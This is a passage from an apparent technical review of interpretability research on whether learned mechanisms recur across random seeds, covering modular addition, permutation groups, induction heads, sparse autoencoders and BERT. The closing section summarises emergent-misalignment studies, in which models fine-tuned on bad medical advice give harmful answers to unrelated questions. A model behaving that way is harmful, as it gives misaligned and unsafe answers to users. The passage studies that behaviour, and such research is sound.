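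A gradient symmetry as low as 33% is surprising for a network whose neurons receive a disc. One possible explanation is that gradients measure the response to small changes in the embeddings that no actual input produces, while the disc describes only actual inputs. Another is that the small part of the signal outside the disc matters. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that a few neurons in networks with ordinary attention also contain a wave in a + b, and they describe attention as a weak non-linearity.

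Variance alone can't settle this, because a signal with little variance can still affect the answer. Replacing the attention weights in a supposed Clock network with their averages would be a more direct test. If the network multiplies through attention, it should start making many mistakes, whereas a Pizza network should be largely unaffected.

### Networks that combine permutations

A similar dispute concerns permutations, or ways of rearranging a set of objects. The network receives two of the 120 permutations of five objects and has to output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying both. Like modular addition, this task involves a group, a set whose elements can be combined and undone. Unlike in modular addition, the order matters when combining permutations.

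*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes two rival accounts of these networks. Chughtai and colleagues claimed in 2023 that the networks represent each permutation as a matrix and combine permutations by multiplying the matrices. This generalizes Clock, since adding angles is the same as combining rotations. Stander and colleagues later argued, from the same architecture and task, that the networks use cosets, such as the set of all permutations that move object 1 to position 2.

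Wu and colleagues found a structure that connects the two accounts. In a network trained on the permutations of four objects, some of the weights contain four vectors that point to the corners of a tetrahedron. Each permutation corresponds to a matrix that rotates or reflects the tetrahedron, mapping its corners onto one another. These are the matrices in the first account, and the permutations that move one given corner to another given corner form a coset, as in the second account.

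The network uses these corners to score each possible answer. Let x and y be the two permutations, z a possible answer, and ρ the function that turns a permutation into its matrix. The score adds up contributions from every pair of corners b and b′:

score(z) = − sum of [b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′] × relu(v · (b − b′))

where v is a fixed vector. If z is right, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the permutation that changes nothing, and the bracket is simply b · b′. This is largest when b and b′ are the same corner, but then the relu term is zero. The right answer therefore avoids the largest values in a sum with a minus sign in front, which tends to make its score the highest. For some kinds of matrix, Wu and colleagues prove that it always does.

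They checked the account by turning it into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. If the account describes the network well, the program can use the network's regularities to run faster than testing every input. For permutations of five objects, the program ran three times faster and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks. They could not get useful guarantees from either earlier account alone.

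This is stronger evidence than a good fit, because the guarantee covers every input and accounts for approximation errors. But it doesn't show how the other 55% of networks work. They might use a different mechanism, or the same one less cleanly, which would make the bound too loose.

The two teams seeking a unified account also assess the earlier accounts differently. Wu and colleagues consider both incomplete, while McCracken and colleagues say that Stander and colleagues refuted the matrix account. McCracken and colleagues also conjecture that exact or approximate cosets will appear in networks trained on any group, but they have not tested this for groups between the cyclic groups of modular addition and the full permutation groups.

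### Testing two networks for the same mechanism

In these disputes, researchers first described each network and then argued about whether the descriptions matched. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a test, Congruity, that compares two networks without describing either one's algorithm:

1. Make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged.
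2. Measure how well a linear map can convert the internal activations of one network into those of another, and the reverse.
3. Check whether each network is closer to its own variants than to the other network.

If the two networks share an algorithm, their own variants should be closer only about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If their own variants are always closer, the score is 0.

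The paper applied the test to six hand-built transformers, with 100 generated versions of each. The transformers check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count, each with a different algorithm. Pairs of versions with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged only 0.01.

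For IOI, earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two of the Pythia models unexpectedly resembled a GPT-2 model, and the paper gives no firm explanation for this.

Congruity would need to be adjusted before it could help with the dispute over modular addition. Suppose two Pizza networks follow the same steps but use different frequencies. A linear map can't turn a wave of one frequency into a wave of another, so the test would probably classify their algorithms as different. McCracken and colleagues avoid this problem by renumbering the inputs so that every wave has a frequency of 1. Renumbering would help the test too, but it requires deciding beforehand that frequency doesn't matter.

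A linear map can turn a torus into a disc by adding coordinates, but no linear map can recover the original four coordinates from the two sums. Congruity requires a good match in both directions, so by that measure the two shapes should count as different. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, however, regard the disc as a projection of the torus and count both as instances of one solution.

### The level of description decides the verdict

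Whether the mechanism for modular addition is contingent depends on how much detail a description includes:

| Level of description | What successful networks have | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Particular frequencies | Different sets from different seeds | Contingent |
| Clock or Pizza | Both, or only Pizza | Disputed |
| Shape in the first layer | Mostly discs if the network adds the embeddings, tori if it places them side by side | Contingent across architectures |
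| A few waves that agree at the right answer | The same pattern wherever the networks have learned embeddings | Possibly necessary |

Yip and colleagues found that most of their networks used three to five main frequencies, spread about evenly over the possible values. With a modulus of 59, there are 29 distinct frequencies and 23,751 ways to choose four of them, so networks trained from different seeds will rarely use the same set.

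The last row is less certain because it depends on which networks the reference class includes. If the class also includes MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings, even the small number of frequencies is contingent. Zhong and colleagues' networks without circular embeddings are another possible exception. But these networks may still combine waves of several frequencies in a less tidy arrangement, since plotting such waves against one another produces curves like some of those the team saw.

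The right level of description depends on how the result will be used. A monitoring tool that reads the sum from a wave of frequency 17 would fail on most networks trained from other seeds, even if all of them use Pizza. A tool that first searches for the frequencies could work on all of them, and it might also work on Clock networks if it reads only the final logits.

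## Repeating training with other random seeds

The most direct way to find out how often training produces a mechanism is to train several models that differ only in seed and count how many contain it. Researchers can train hundreds of modular-addition networks because the networks are small, but cross-seed studies of language models mostly have between four and nine runs. Counts this small support weaker conclusions than they seem to, especially when all the runs agree.

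### What a handful of runs can show

Let q be the share of successful runs that use some alternative to mechanism M. If the runs are independent, the probability that all n of them use M is (1 − q)ⁿ. A team that finds M in every run can ask how large q could be before this outcome becomes very unlikely, say 5%. Setting (1 − q)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives the 95% upper bound:

upper bound on q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

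| Runs, all with M | Upper bound on the share of alternatives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even if five runs all learn the same mechanism, an alternative could therefore still appear in almost half of all runs. An alternative with a true share of 10% would not appear in 59% of five-run studies or in 39% of nine-run studies. The upper bound on an alternative's share never reaches zero, so counting runs can make it more plausible that a mechanism is necessary but can't establish this the way Sanford and colleagues' proof did for one-layer transformers.

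A single run that uses a different mechanism shows that M is contingent, but not how common the alternative is. If one of four runs uses the alternative, the 95% confidence interval for its share of all runs is about 1% to 81%.

### What the bound assumes

The formula treats the runs as independent draws from the reference class. If a team varies the initial weights but keeps the data order fixed, the bound applies only to networks trained with that data order.

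The run in which researchers discovered M shouldn't count towards n. They defined M by looking at that network, so it was certain to have M. A team that describes a circuit in one model and then finds it in four new ones has four tests, not five, so the bound is 53% rather than 45%.

The formula also assumes that researchers would recognize an alternative mechanism. If their test detects an alternative with probability d, the chance that every run appears to use M is (1 − dq)ⁿ, and researchers must divide the upper bound by d. With 59 runs and a test that detects half of the alternatives, the bound is about 10% instead of 5%. Tests can miss alternatives because researchers usually design them around the first network, and a loose criterion may then count almost any network that produces the right output as using M.

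Finally, researchers have to decide which runs succeeded. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained eight models with the GPT-2 small architecture that differed only in initial weights and data order. Five reached a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) between 19.0 and 19.7. The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5, and he excluded them before measuring how interpretable any of the models were.

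The order of those two steps matters, because the failed models looked more interpretable. On one measure of how well one can tell from a unit's weights which inputs activate it, they scored between 40.7 and 49.2, compared with 33.6 to 38.4 for the good models. Their early layers also had much less variety in their internal states. A team that kept the runs with the cleanest circuits could have studied the three worst language models.

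### The universality hypothesis

Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis in *Zoom In* (2020), an essay on circuits in image-recognition networks that predates most of this evidence. The hypothesis is that similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. Their evidence included curve-detecting neurons, which they found in several well-known vision networks, but they presented the hypothesis as speculative. They suggested that if it were true, researchers might compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it were mostly false, it might make more sense to concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society.

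The strongest form of the hypothesis implies that every feature and circuit is necessary relative to a very broad reference class. A weaker form implies only that some of them recur often. Whether a mechanism recurs can also depend on the level of description, as Clock and Pizza show, and the results for language models differ considerably between levels.

### Neurons and circuits

Individual neurons mostly don't recur across seeds. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues ran the same text through models trained from five different seeds and looked for neurons that were consistently active on the same inputs. Only 1% to 5% of neurons were, and those usually had a clear interpretation.

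This is weak evidence that the models represent different things. Features often involve many neurons, so a neuron in one network might have no single counterpart in another even if every feature had one.

Circuits look more consistent. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges et al., 2024) tracked circuits for simple tasks, including IOI, through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Models of different sizes developed the abilities, and the types of attention head behind them, after training on similar amounts of text. Particular heads sometimes lost their role during training and others took over, but the overall algorithm stayed the same.

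However, Tigges and colleagues mainly compared model sizes and stages of training rather than repeated runs. Two checkpoints from one run share a history, so finding the same algorithm in both doesn't show that another seed would have led to it. The models of different sizes also belong to one family and were trained on the same text. The consistency may not extend much further, since the IOI circuits researchers have found in Pythia differ from those in GPT-2.

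### How mechanisms develop under different seeds

Researchers can also compare runs by when and in what order their mechanisms form. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) did this in *Embryology of a Language Model* for a language model with 3 million parameters, 16 attention heads in two layers and no MLPs. They trained it from four seeds, varying both the initial weights and the order of the data.

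Their method measures how each head is involved in predicting each token. It makes many small random changes to the head's weights, favouring changes that keep the model's overall loss low, and calculates

susceptibility = −covariance(rise in overall loss, token's loss − overall loss)

When the value is negative, changes to the head that improve the model overall also tend to make this token more probable, which suggests that the head helps predict it. A positive value suggests that the head works against that prediction. Each token in its context gets 16 values, one per head, and the standard technique UMAP compresses these into a two-dimensional map.

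Tokens of the same kind lie together on the map. Numbers form a streak, word endings form a stripe, and the kinds of repeated sequences that induction heads handle separate from the rest while those heads are forming. A cluster of spaces and line breaks also grows out of the main body. Wang, Baker and colleagues report that the same kinds of token tend to occupy the same regions under all four seeds, and that the maps develop in very similar ways, with some differences.

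This similarity is less specific than a shared circuit. A single direction accounts for about 95% of the variation in the 16 numbers at the end of training, and it mostly reflects whether the heads as a group promote or suppress a token. Two networks could match on that and still divide the work among their heads differently. The shared setup may also explain part of the similarity. The team attributes the importance of spaces in this model partly to its tokenizer, which often makes a space a token of its own. All four runs used that tokenizer, so the cluster of spaces could be nearly universal across seeds but absent from models with another tokenizer.

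In the nine additional runs of Pythia's 14-million-parameter model, the ability to handle ambiguous words developed at similar times but in different layers. *Start Making Sense(s)* examined 154 checkpoints from each run. It measured how strongly each attention head attended from an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" or "friendly lamb", to the word before it that settles the meaning. It also measured how well distances between the model's vectors for "lamb" in different sentences predicted people's judgments of how related the meanings were.

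Both measures changed sharply at similar points in every run, and attention changed most between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended most strongly to the informative word was in layer 3 in roughly half the runs and in layer 4 in the others. With nine runs, this split is compatible with a true share of about 14% to 86% for either layer. *Start Making Sense(s)* treats the result as a sign that different mechanisms may support the same ability, and attributes it to different initial weights. But van der Wal and colleagues, who trained these runs, also changed the data order, so either difference could be responsible.

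A move to the next layer may be only a change of location. To find out, researchers would need to know what the heads do, but they tested this only in the original model. In that model, the head with the strongest attention mostly attended to the previous word, whatever it was. When the phrase became "friendly sort of lamb", this head attended to "of", while another head in the same layer still attended to "friendly". Ranking heads by their attention in the original sentences can't distinguish these two kinds, so the top heads in the nine runs may not all have the same role. Ablation showed that both heads contributed in the original model, but the paper doesn't report this experiment for the other runs.

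### One bracket task, two specialized layers

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports a clearer exception in transformers with two layers of one head each, trained on sequences of correctly nested brackets. To predict which bracket can close next, a network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

In most of Sharma and colleagues' networks, the second layer's head does this by putting about 98% or more of its attention on the right opening bracket. When they blocked that link in networks trained on harder versions of the task, accuracy on distant pairs fell by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random link. They describe the routing as stable across seeds, but they report one additional run in which the first layer's attention became specialized instead, with comparable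 accuracy on distant pairs. They do not establish how that network works.

The odd network probably hasn't just moved the same search one layer earlier. Consider these two beginnings, each of which ends with a round bracket in sixth place:

| Sequence so far | Most recent open bracket |
|---|---|
| `( { ( [ ] )` | `{`, in second place |
| `( { ( [ ( )` | `[`, in fourth place |

A first-layer head compares only tokens and their positions, because no earlier layer has worked out which brackets have closed. The second, fourth and sixth tokens are the same in both sequences, so the head at the sixth token must attend more to the same candidate both times, which is wrong in one of the sequences. A second-layer head can avoid this error if the first layer has collected information about the brackets in between. In the odd network, later parts must somehow make up for the information the first-layer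 head lacks, which suggests that the network differs in the steps it carries out and not just in the layer it uses.

A second task produced a similar exception, but this one looks more like a change in the mechanism's location. Four networks learned to match a verb to its subject across up to three distracting nouns, all with over 99% accuracy. In three, blocking the second layer's attention link from the verb position to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth also sent the information through the first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when Sharma and colleagues blocked the links in both layers. All the sentences follow a template, so position may be enough to identify the subject, and a first-layer head could then look it up directly. Not every network in this class of runs needs the second-layer link, but every one tested so far has needed some attention link to the subject.

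### The instrument has a seed too

Studies of features are more complicated because the tool that finds the features is itself a trained model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The SAE has its own random initial weights, so its dictionary can change with its seed even when the network stays the same.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders with different random seeds on one layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features, only about 30% of the features were shared across seeds.

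The size of the dictionary makes a large difference. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained pairs of SAEs with different seeds on vectors from Gemini Embedding 2, a Google model that turns text into a list of numbers. They counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7, and allowed each feature only one match.

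| Features in the dictionary | Matched across seeds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The share falls, but the number of matches keeps growing. Peng and colleagues explain this with a theory in which activations are built from a fixed set of "atomic" features. A small dictionary has room only for the most common ones, and a larger one adds rarer features that it learns less reliably. They found that common features were more likely to recur in every larger SAE, which fits the theory. But the seed comparison has only one pair at each size, and the largest pair allowed 64 active features per text instead of 32, so dictionary size may not be the only cause of the drop.

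This variation is not evidence that the network could have had other features. Nobody retrained the network, and both SAEs in each pair decomposed the same activations, so the differences between them bear only on the description claim, as with the rival explanations of one XOR network.

The strongest theoretical result in the paper also concerns only the description claim. Peng and colleagues assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K atomic features, and that these features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that no other dictionary can then describe all the activations with fewer than K features per input, and that any smaller dictionary needs at least 2K features for some inputs. If real networks met these conditions, each network's features would have a unique efficient description, but another seed could still produce a network with a different one.

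To separate variation between SAEs from variation between networks, researchers can train several networks with different seeds, train several SAEs on each, and compare agreement within a network to agreement between networks. If two SAEs on the same network shared 55% of their features and SAEs on different networks shared 50%, most of the disagreement would come from the SAEs. If SAEs on the same network shared 90%, the drop to 50% would be much better evidence that the networks differ. Researchers have to match features by how they respond to the same texts, because separately trained networks don't share a coordinate system.

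### Similar representations and different mechanisms

Some researchers expect networks to converge even when their architectures and training data differ. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as models become larger and learn more varied tasks, they represent the same underlying reality in increasingly similar ways. The name compares images and text to the shadows in Plato's cave, which are all the prisoners see of real objects.

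Huh and colleagues mainly measure similarity by comparing neighbours. Given a set of pictures with captions, they find the items closest to each picture in a vision model and the items closest to its caption in a language model, then calculate the fraction of neighbours the two lists share. The overlap was greater for better language models. But the highest scores were only about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and they left open whether this indicates weak alignment or strong alignment with a lot of noise. Some similarity measures also rise with the number of dimensions even for unrelated representations, so a trend with model size needs to be compared against chance.

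Peng and colleagues suggest a version of the hypothesis for features, in which different models draw on the same "platonic atoms" but assign them different directions. They compared two SAEs, each with about 131,000 features, one trained on Gemini Embedding 2 and the other on an embedding model from Nvidia. About 11,000 features (8% of each dictionary) had a partner in the other SAE whose activity on the same texts correlated at 0.7 or higher, and about 27,000 (21%) had one at 0.5 or higher. Some shared features were surprisingly specific, such as those for mechanical bearings and milkvetch species. It is unclear how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the models, because two SAEs of this size might disagree nearly as much even if both were trained on the same model.

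Even perfect similarity between representations would not show that two networks share a mechanism, because different computations can produce the same representation. The averaging and division programs for finding the fraction of "a" tokens work differently but end with the same number at every position, so comparing their final states would not distinguish them.

Networks can also share an algorithm but have dissimilar representations. For example, two networks could add modulo 59 by the same steps, each placing the numbers on a single circle, but one with frequency 1 and the other with frequency 2. The nearest neighbours of 10 would be 9 and 11 in the first network, and 39 and 40 in the second. A measure like Huh and colleagues' that compared each number's two nearest neighbours would find none in common for any number.

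A network also doesn't necessarily use what it represents. In Sharma and colleagues' bracket networks, a linear model could estimate the number of open brackets from the residual stream, with a correlation of 0.67. Removing the directions that the linear model relied on had almost no effect on the networks' accuracy. Similar representations help when transferring a readout from one model to another, but claims about mechanisms require interventions in both.

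### Models that developers train once

The cross-seed studies of language models described here cover models of up to a few hundred million parameters. Developers rarely repeat their largest training runs, because a second run costs about as much as the first. A mechanism discovered in such a model therefore usually has no replications, and the discovery run doesn't count as a test. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of seeds lack the mechanism would take 59 more runs, all of which would have to contain it. Researchers can afford to train thousands of seeds only for very small models, as in one study of competing induction mechanisms.

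Small models are an imperfect substitute for large ones. Huang and colleagues found that larger recurrent networks resembled one another more, so results from small models might overstate how much large models vary between seeds. The role of a single head also changes with model size. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, ablating the selected heads reduced performance about 30 times as much in the 14-million-parameter model as in the 410-million-parameter model. Only the larger model had heads that found the informative word across different sentence structures. A head that varies between seeds of the small model may therefore have no clear counterpart in the large one.

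Kwok and colleagues found that small changes lead to separate solutions only if they come early in training. If researchers try to save compute by copying a large model late in training and continuing each copy with a new data order, much of what could have varied may already be fixed, and the copies would be more alike than models from independent runs.

Researchers can also compare models from different developers. Oskin applied his method to twelve such models with up to 7 billion parameters. He looked for the smallest set of components that could still produce a given prediction when he switched off all the others at that position, and found sets of 2 to 16. This suggests that small sufficient sets are common, but not that the components do the same things in each model. If a mechanism recurs across developers, it has appeared despite differences in architecture and data as well as seed.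 If it doesn't recur, any of these differences could be the reason. The 95% bound doesn't apply to these comparisons, since the available models aren't random draws from a defined class.

### Looking for what stays the same

If components vary between runs, researchers can look for a description that doesn't. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make this the last of five principles for moving from observations to mechanisms. The first four ask researchers to:

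- treat the choice of unit, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis
- check that the network uses the information it represents
- identify what a component does as well as whether it matters
- work out how the components depend on one another.

The fifth is to test which parts of the resulting account stay the same across conditions and implementations, such as other seeds, and then reconsider whether the original unit was the right one.

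Hu and colleagues cite Tigges and colleagues' circuits, in which the algorithm was more stable than the heads that carried it out. They also cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, in which individual SAE features changed with the SAE's seed but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. Because that study varied the SAE's seed, its result is better evidence about the SAE than about what another training run of the network would produce.

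A sufficiently abstract description fits every successful network, so an invariant across seeds is informative only if it rules something out. "The network retrieves the subject through attention" does so because it implies that blocking all attention links to the subject will destroy accuracy, which could be false for some networks.

Hu and colleagues propose their principles but don't test whether researchers who follow them reach more reliable conclusions. Also, if researchers revise a description to fit an exception, that exception can't serve as an independent test of the revised description. In the subject–verb task, the broader claim about attention fits all four networks, but it fits the fourth partly because it was stated broadly to account for that network's behaviour. Testing the claim would require training networks from new seeds, with the description fixed in advance.

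## Changing the training to produce or block a mechanism

Training more networks from new seeds shows how often a mechanism appears, but not why it appears or what a network learns without it. Researchers can investigate both by changing the training. If they block a mechanism from the start and the network still learns the task, they can examine the alternative it learned.

Ablating a finished model can't do this, because the rest of the network has already adapted to the mechanism. As Barez and colleagues point out, removing an induction head from a trained model doesn't show that the formation of induction heads gave the model its ability to learn from context. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* tested this claim by changing the architecture so that each key already contained information about the previous token. An induction head then needed no helper in an earlier layer. One-layer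 models with this change acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual. (The lower bound for one-layer transformers doesn't cover the modified models, because its proof assumes that a position's key depends on no other token.)

Researchers have several ways to intervene on training:

- They can change the initial weights, the data or the loss, and then train as usual.
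- They can hold some activations at chosen values throughout training (clamping).
- They can copy a partly trained network from a checkpoint, which is a saved set of weights, then change one thing in the copy and continue training both.
- They can remove a mechanism from a trained network and train it further.

Branching from a checkpoint comes closest to showing what a particular network would have become if its training had been changed, because the two copies have the same training history up to the change. The other methods are better suited to finding out what a training procedure tends to produce.

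### Three induction circuits in one network

An induction circuit needs two heads in different layers, so a transformer with three layers of one head each has three possible induction circuits. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) studies which of them forms. The networks were given four pairs of tokens, followed by the first token of one of the pairs, and had to output the second token of that pair.

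Each circuit depends on a link between its two heads, which is the later head's ability to match the current token against what the earlier head wrote. Musat and colleagues drew the initial strength of each of two links, 1–2 and 2–3, at random between 0 and 0.6, and started everything else they trained at zero. After training, they rebuilt each network three times, keeping only one circuit each time, and counted the circuit with the lowest loss as the winner. They repeated this for several thousand seeds.

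| Circuit | Head that copies the previous token | Head that finds the match | Initial links that favoured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Strong 1–2 and strong 2–3 |
| 1–3 | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Stronger 1–2 |
| 2–3 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Strong 2–3 |

Circuit 2–3 won when its own parts started out strong, but this wasn't true of the others. Circuit 1–3 benefited from a link it doesn't use, and circuit 1–2 needed a strong link from a rival circuit as well as its own.

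Musat and colleagues explain this by the parts the circuits share. Circuits 1–2 and 1–3 both need the first layer to copy the previous token, so progress on one helps the other. Circuit 2–3 conflicts with both because it uses the same layers differently. A strong 2–3 link may therefore help circuit 1–2 indirectly, by holding back circuit 1–3. This account fits the boundaries between winners, which were sharp between circuit 2–3 and either of the others, but not between 1–2 and 1–3. It also seems to fit the strengths of the parts during training in 12 runs.

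So in this class of runs, the circuit could have formed in different layers. The algorithm is the same in all three cases, and the task was designed to allow few alternatives, since the networks could not memorize which tokens went together. The share of runs in which each circuit prevails also depends on the range of initial strengths, so it is weak evidence about networks with ordinary random weights.

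After every training step, Musat and colleagues also removed any change to the weights outside seven directions, which correspond to the parts of the three circuits, so no fourth mechanism could have formed. In a two-layer model, training restricted in a similar way closely matched unrestricted training, which is some reassurance that the restriction did not change the results much. Musat and colleagues also trained two five-layer networks on a harder task that requires two lookups in a row. The main circuit used layers 1, 3 and 4 in one network and layers 1, 2 and 3 in the other.

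The data can also delay a mechanism by making an easier solution available. Suppose some tokens usually appear with the same partner. A two-layer network can memorize these pairs, and in the experiments it did so before it formed an induction head. Memorization then answers many of the questions, which leaves less error for the induction head to correct. Musat and colleagues prove that the gradient towards the induction head shrinks to about this fraction of its normal size:

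r + (1 − r)v

Here r is the share of questions about rare tokens, which the network can't memorize, and v is the share of the remaining questions where the partner in the prompt differs from the memorized one. If both are 10%, the fraction is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Repeating the relevant pair b times in a long prompt instead increases the gradient by a factor of about b. Both results assume a simplified transformer, and the first also assumes a very large vocabulary and a fully formed memorized solution.

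### Training with one head at a time

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues clamped activations in two-layer transformers with eight heads per layer. Each network saw two images with random labels and then had to label a third image from one of the same two classes. Without clamping, a network guessed between the two labels for a long time, then its accuracy rose quickly from 50% to 99.99% as several induction heads formed in the second layer.

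Ablating the strongest of these, head 3, from the trained network lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, and ablating any other single head had almost no effect. This left open whether the network had needed several heads to learn. Singh and colleagues therefore retrained the network eight times from the same initial weights, each time with a different second-layer head left on and the others switched off. All eight networks learned the task almost perfectly, though more slowly. In this setup, learning the task therefore doesn't require any particular second-layer head, or more than one of them.

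These runs did not predict the ordinary run very well. Head 3 learned fastest alone and formed first in the full network. But head 1, which formed second in the full network, was the third slowest alone. Singh and colleagues suggest that head 3 may have made head 1 easier to learn. How a head behaves alone is therefore uncertain evidence about what it would do in an ordinary network that lacked only head 3.

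They also used clamping to explain why the ability appears so suddenly. Their toy model has several parts that matter only in combination. With one number for each part, the loss is

loss = ½(1 − abc)²

and gradient descent raises a at a rate proportional to bc(1 − abc). If all three numbers are 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. If b and c are already 1, it is 0.9, or 90 times faster. Each part thus makes slow progress until the others have developed, after which they all improve quickly. Clamping b and c at their final values turns the sudden change into a smooth curve.

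Singh and colleagues used the same approach to divide the induction circuit into three parts: copying information about the previous token, finding the match, and copying the label to the output. When they supplied the first part, the sudden improvement came after about 75,000 training iterations instead of 200,000. When only the last part remained to be learned, the loss fell smoothly. More image classes delayed the circuit by making the match harder to learn, while more labels delayed it by slowing down how quickly the model learned to copy them.

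### Suppressing attention to grammar

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) blocked a structure from forming while training BERT, a more realistic language model. BERT is a transformer that predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. Some of its attention heads normally learn to attend to grammatical relations, such as the link from a verb to its object. This structure forms abruptly, and accuracy on a test of grammar rises soon afterward.

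To control the structure, the team added a term to the loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × (sum of attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ penalizes this attention and a negative λ rewards it. They trained three seeds with each setting and compared the models after 100,000 steps:

| Grammatical attention | Loss on hidden words | Grammar test | Language-understanding tests |
|---|---|---|---|
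| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Suppression prevented the usual jump in grammatical ability. The loss dropped at around step 6,000, earlier than in ordinary training, and Chen and colleagues take this drop as the start of an alternative strategy. They suggest that the model then uses the whole passage and relies less on how close words are to the hidden one. This describes a tendency rather than a circuit, so the experiment reveals more about the alternative's drawbacks than about how it works.

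Chen and colleagues conclude that the attention structure is necessary for grammatical ability. Their results support a weaker claim, because models without the structure still scored 0.67 on a test where guessing gives 0.5. Those models kept about 70% of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing. Chen and colleagues also note that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of what it lost.

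The penalty may also harm the model in ways unrelated to grammar. Grammatically linked words often help predict a hidden word for other reasons, and the penalty makes all of them harder to use. Rewarding the structure worsened the loss even more than suppressing it did, so pressure on attention can hurt performance even when the structure is present.

Lifting the penalty partway through training helps separate these effects. After brief suppression, the structure formed sooner and more strongly than usual, and the models did slightly better, although this advantage faded with longer training. After long suppression, the usual jump never came, even with the penalty gone. These models lost only a limited amount of quality, which suggests that the penalty itself caused some of the loss in the fully suppressed models. The worst time to lift the penalty was while the alternative strategy was forming.

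### Narrow and general misalignment

A similar intervention addresses a result from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small dataset. Models fine-tuned on harmful examples from one area, such as bad medical advice, often start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues asked why models don't learn to give only bad medical advice in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025).

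After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a chat model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. Mixing in good advice from other areas didn't produce a model that gave bad advice only on medical questions. With one part bad advice to 12 parts good, the general misalignment disappeared, but the rate of bad medical advice also fell to less than 5%.

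What worked was a penalty on any change in behaviour outside medicine:

loss = loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL(original model, fine-tuned model) on other topics

With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. The model can therefore express this narrow solution, and training can reach it. With smaller values of λ, the model could seem narrowly misaligned when it had actually learned a weaker form of the general solution. It became generally misaligned when the team scaled up the changes made by fine-tuning.

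Turner and colleagues then compared narrow and general solutions in three setups: a single vector added to the activations of one layer, and two sizes of adapter (a small set of extra weights). They used two main measures:

- A solution is efficient if it achieves a low loss with a small change to the model. The general solutions reached a lower loss on the medical data and usually needed a smaller change to do so.
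- A solution is stable if disturbing it does little damage. The team replaced the learned change x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is random noise at right angles to x. For any given ε, the loss rose faster for the narrow solutions.

The difference in loss is partly expected, because the team found the narrow solutions under an extra restriction. In a more informative test, the team started from a narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training. In both the vector and adapter setups, the model went back to general misalignment. Some movement was likely once the penalty was gone, but the model could have moved towards a better narrow solution instead.

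It is strange that a generally misaligned model should be better at giving bad medical advice. In the discussion below the post, one suggestion was that a narrow model needs an internal test for whether a question is medical, and that rare mistakes in this test are very costly. Suppose the test works 95% of the time. The model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9 when it works and 0.01 when it fails. A general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.8. The narrow model has the higher average probability, about 0.86, but its average loss is also higher:

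narrow: −0.95 ln 0.9 − 0.05 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.33

general: −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22

Another reader objected that language models are very good at recognizing medical questions, so the test should rarely fail. The team had not yet measured whether it does. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) offers a different reason why training might prefer the general solution, citing a theory of Bayesian learning in which a simpler model can be preferable to a more accurate but more complex one. In these experiments, however, the general solution also fitted the training data better, so there was no need to trade accuracy for simplicity.

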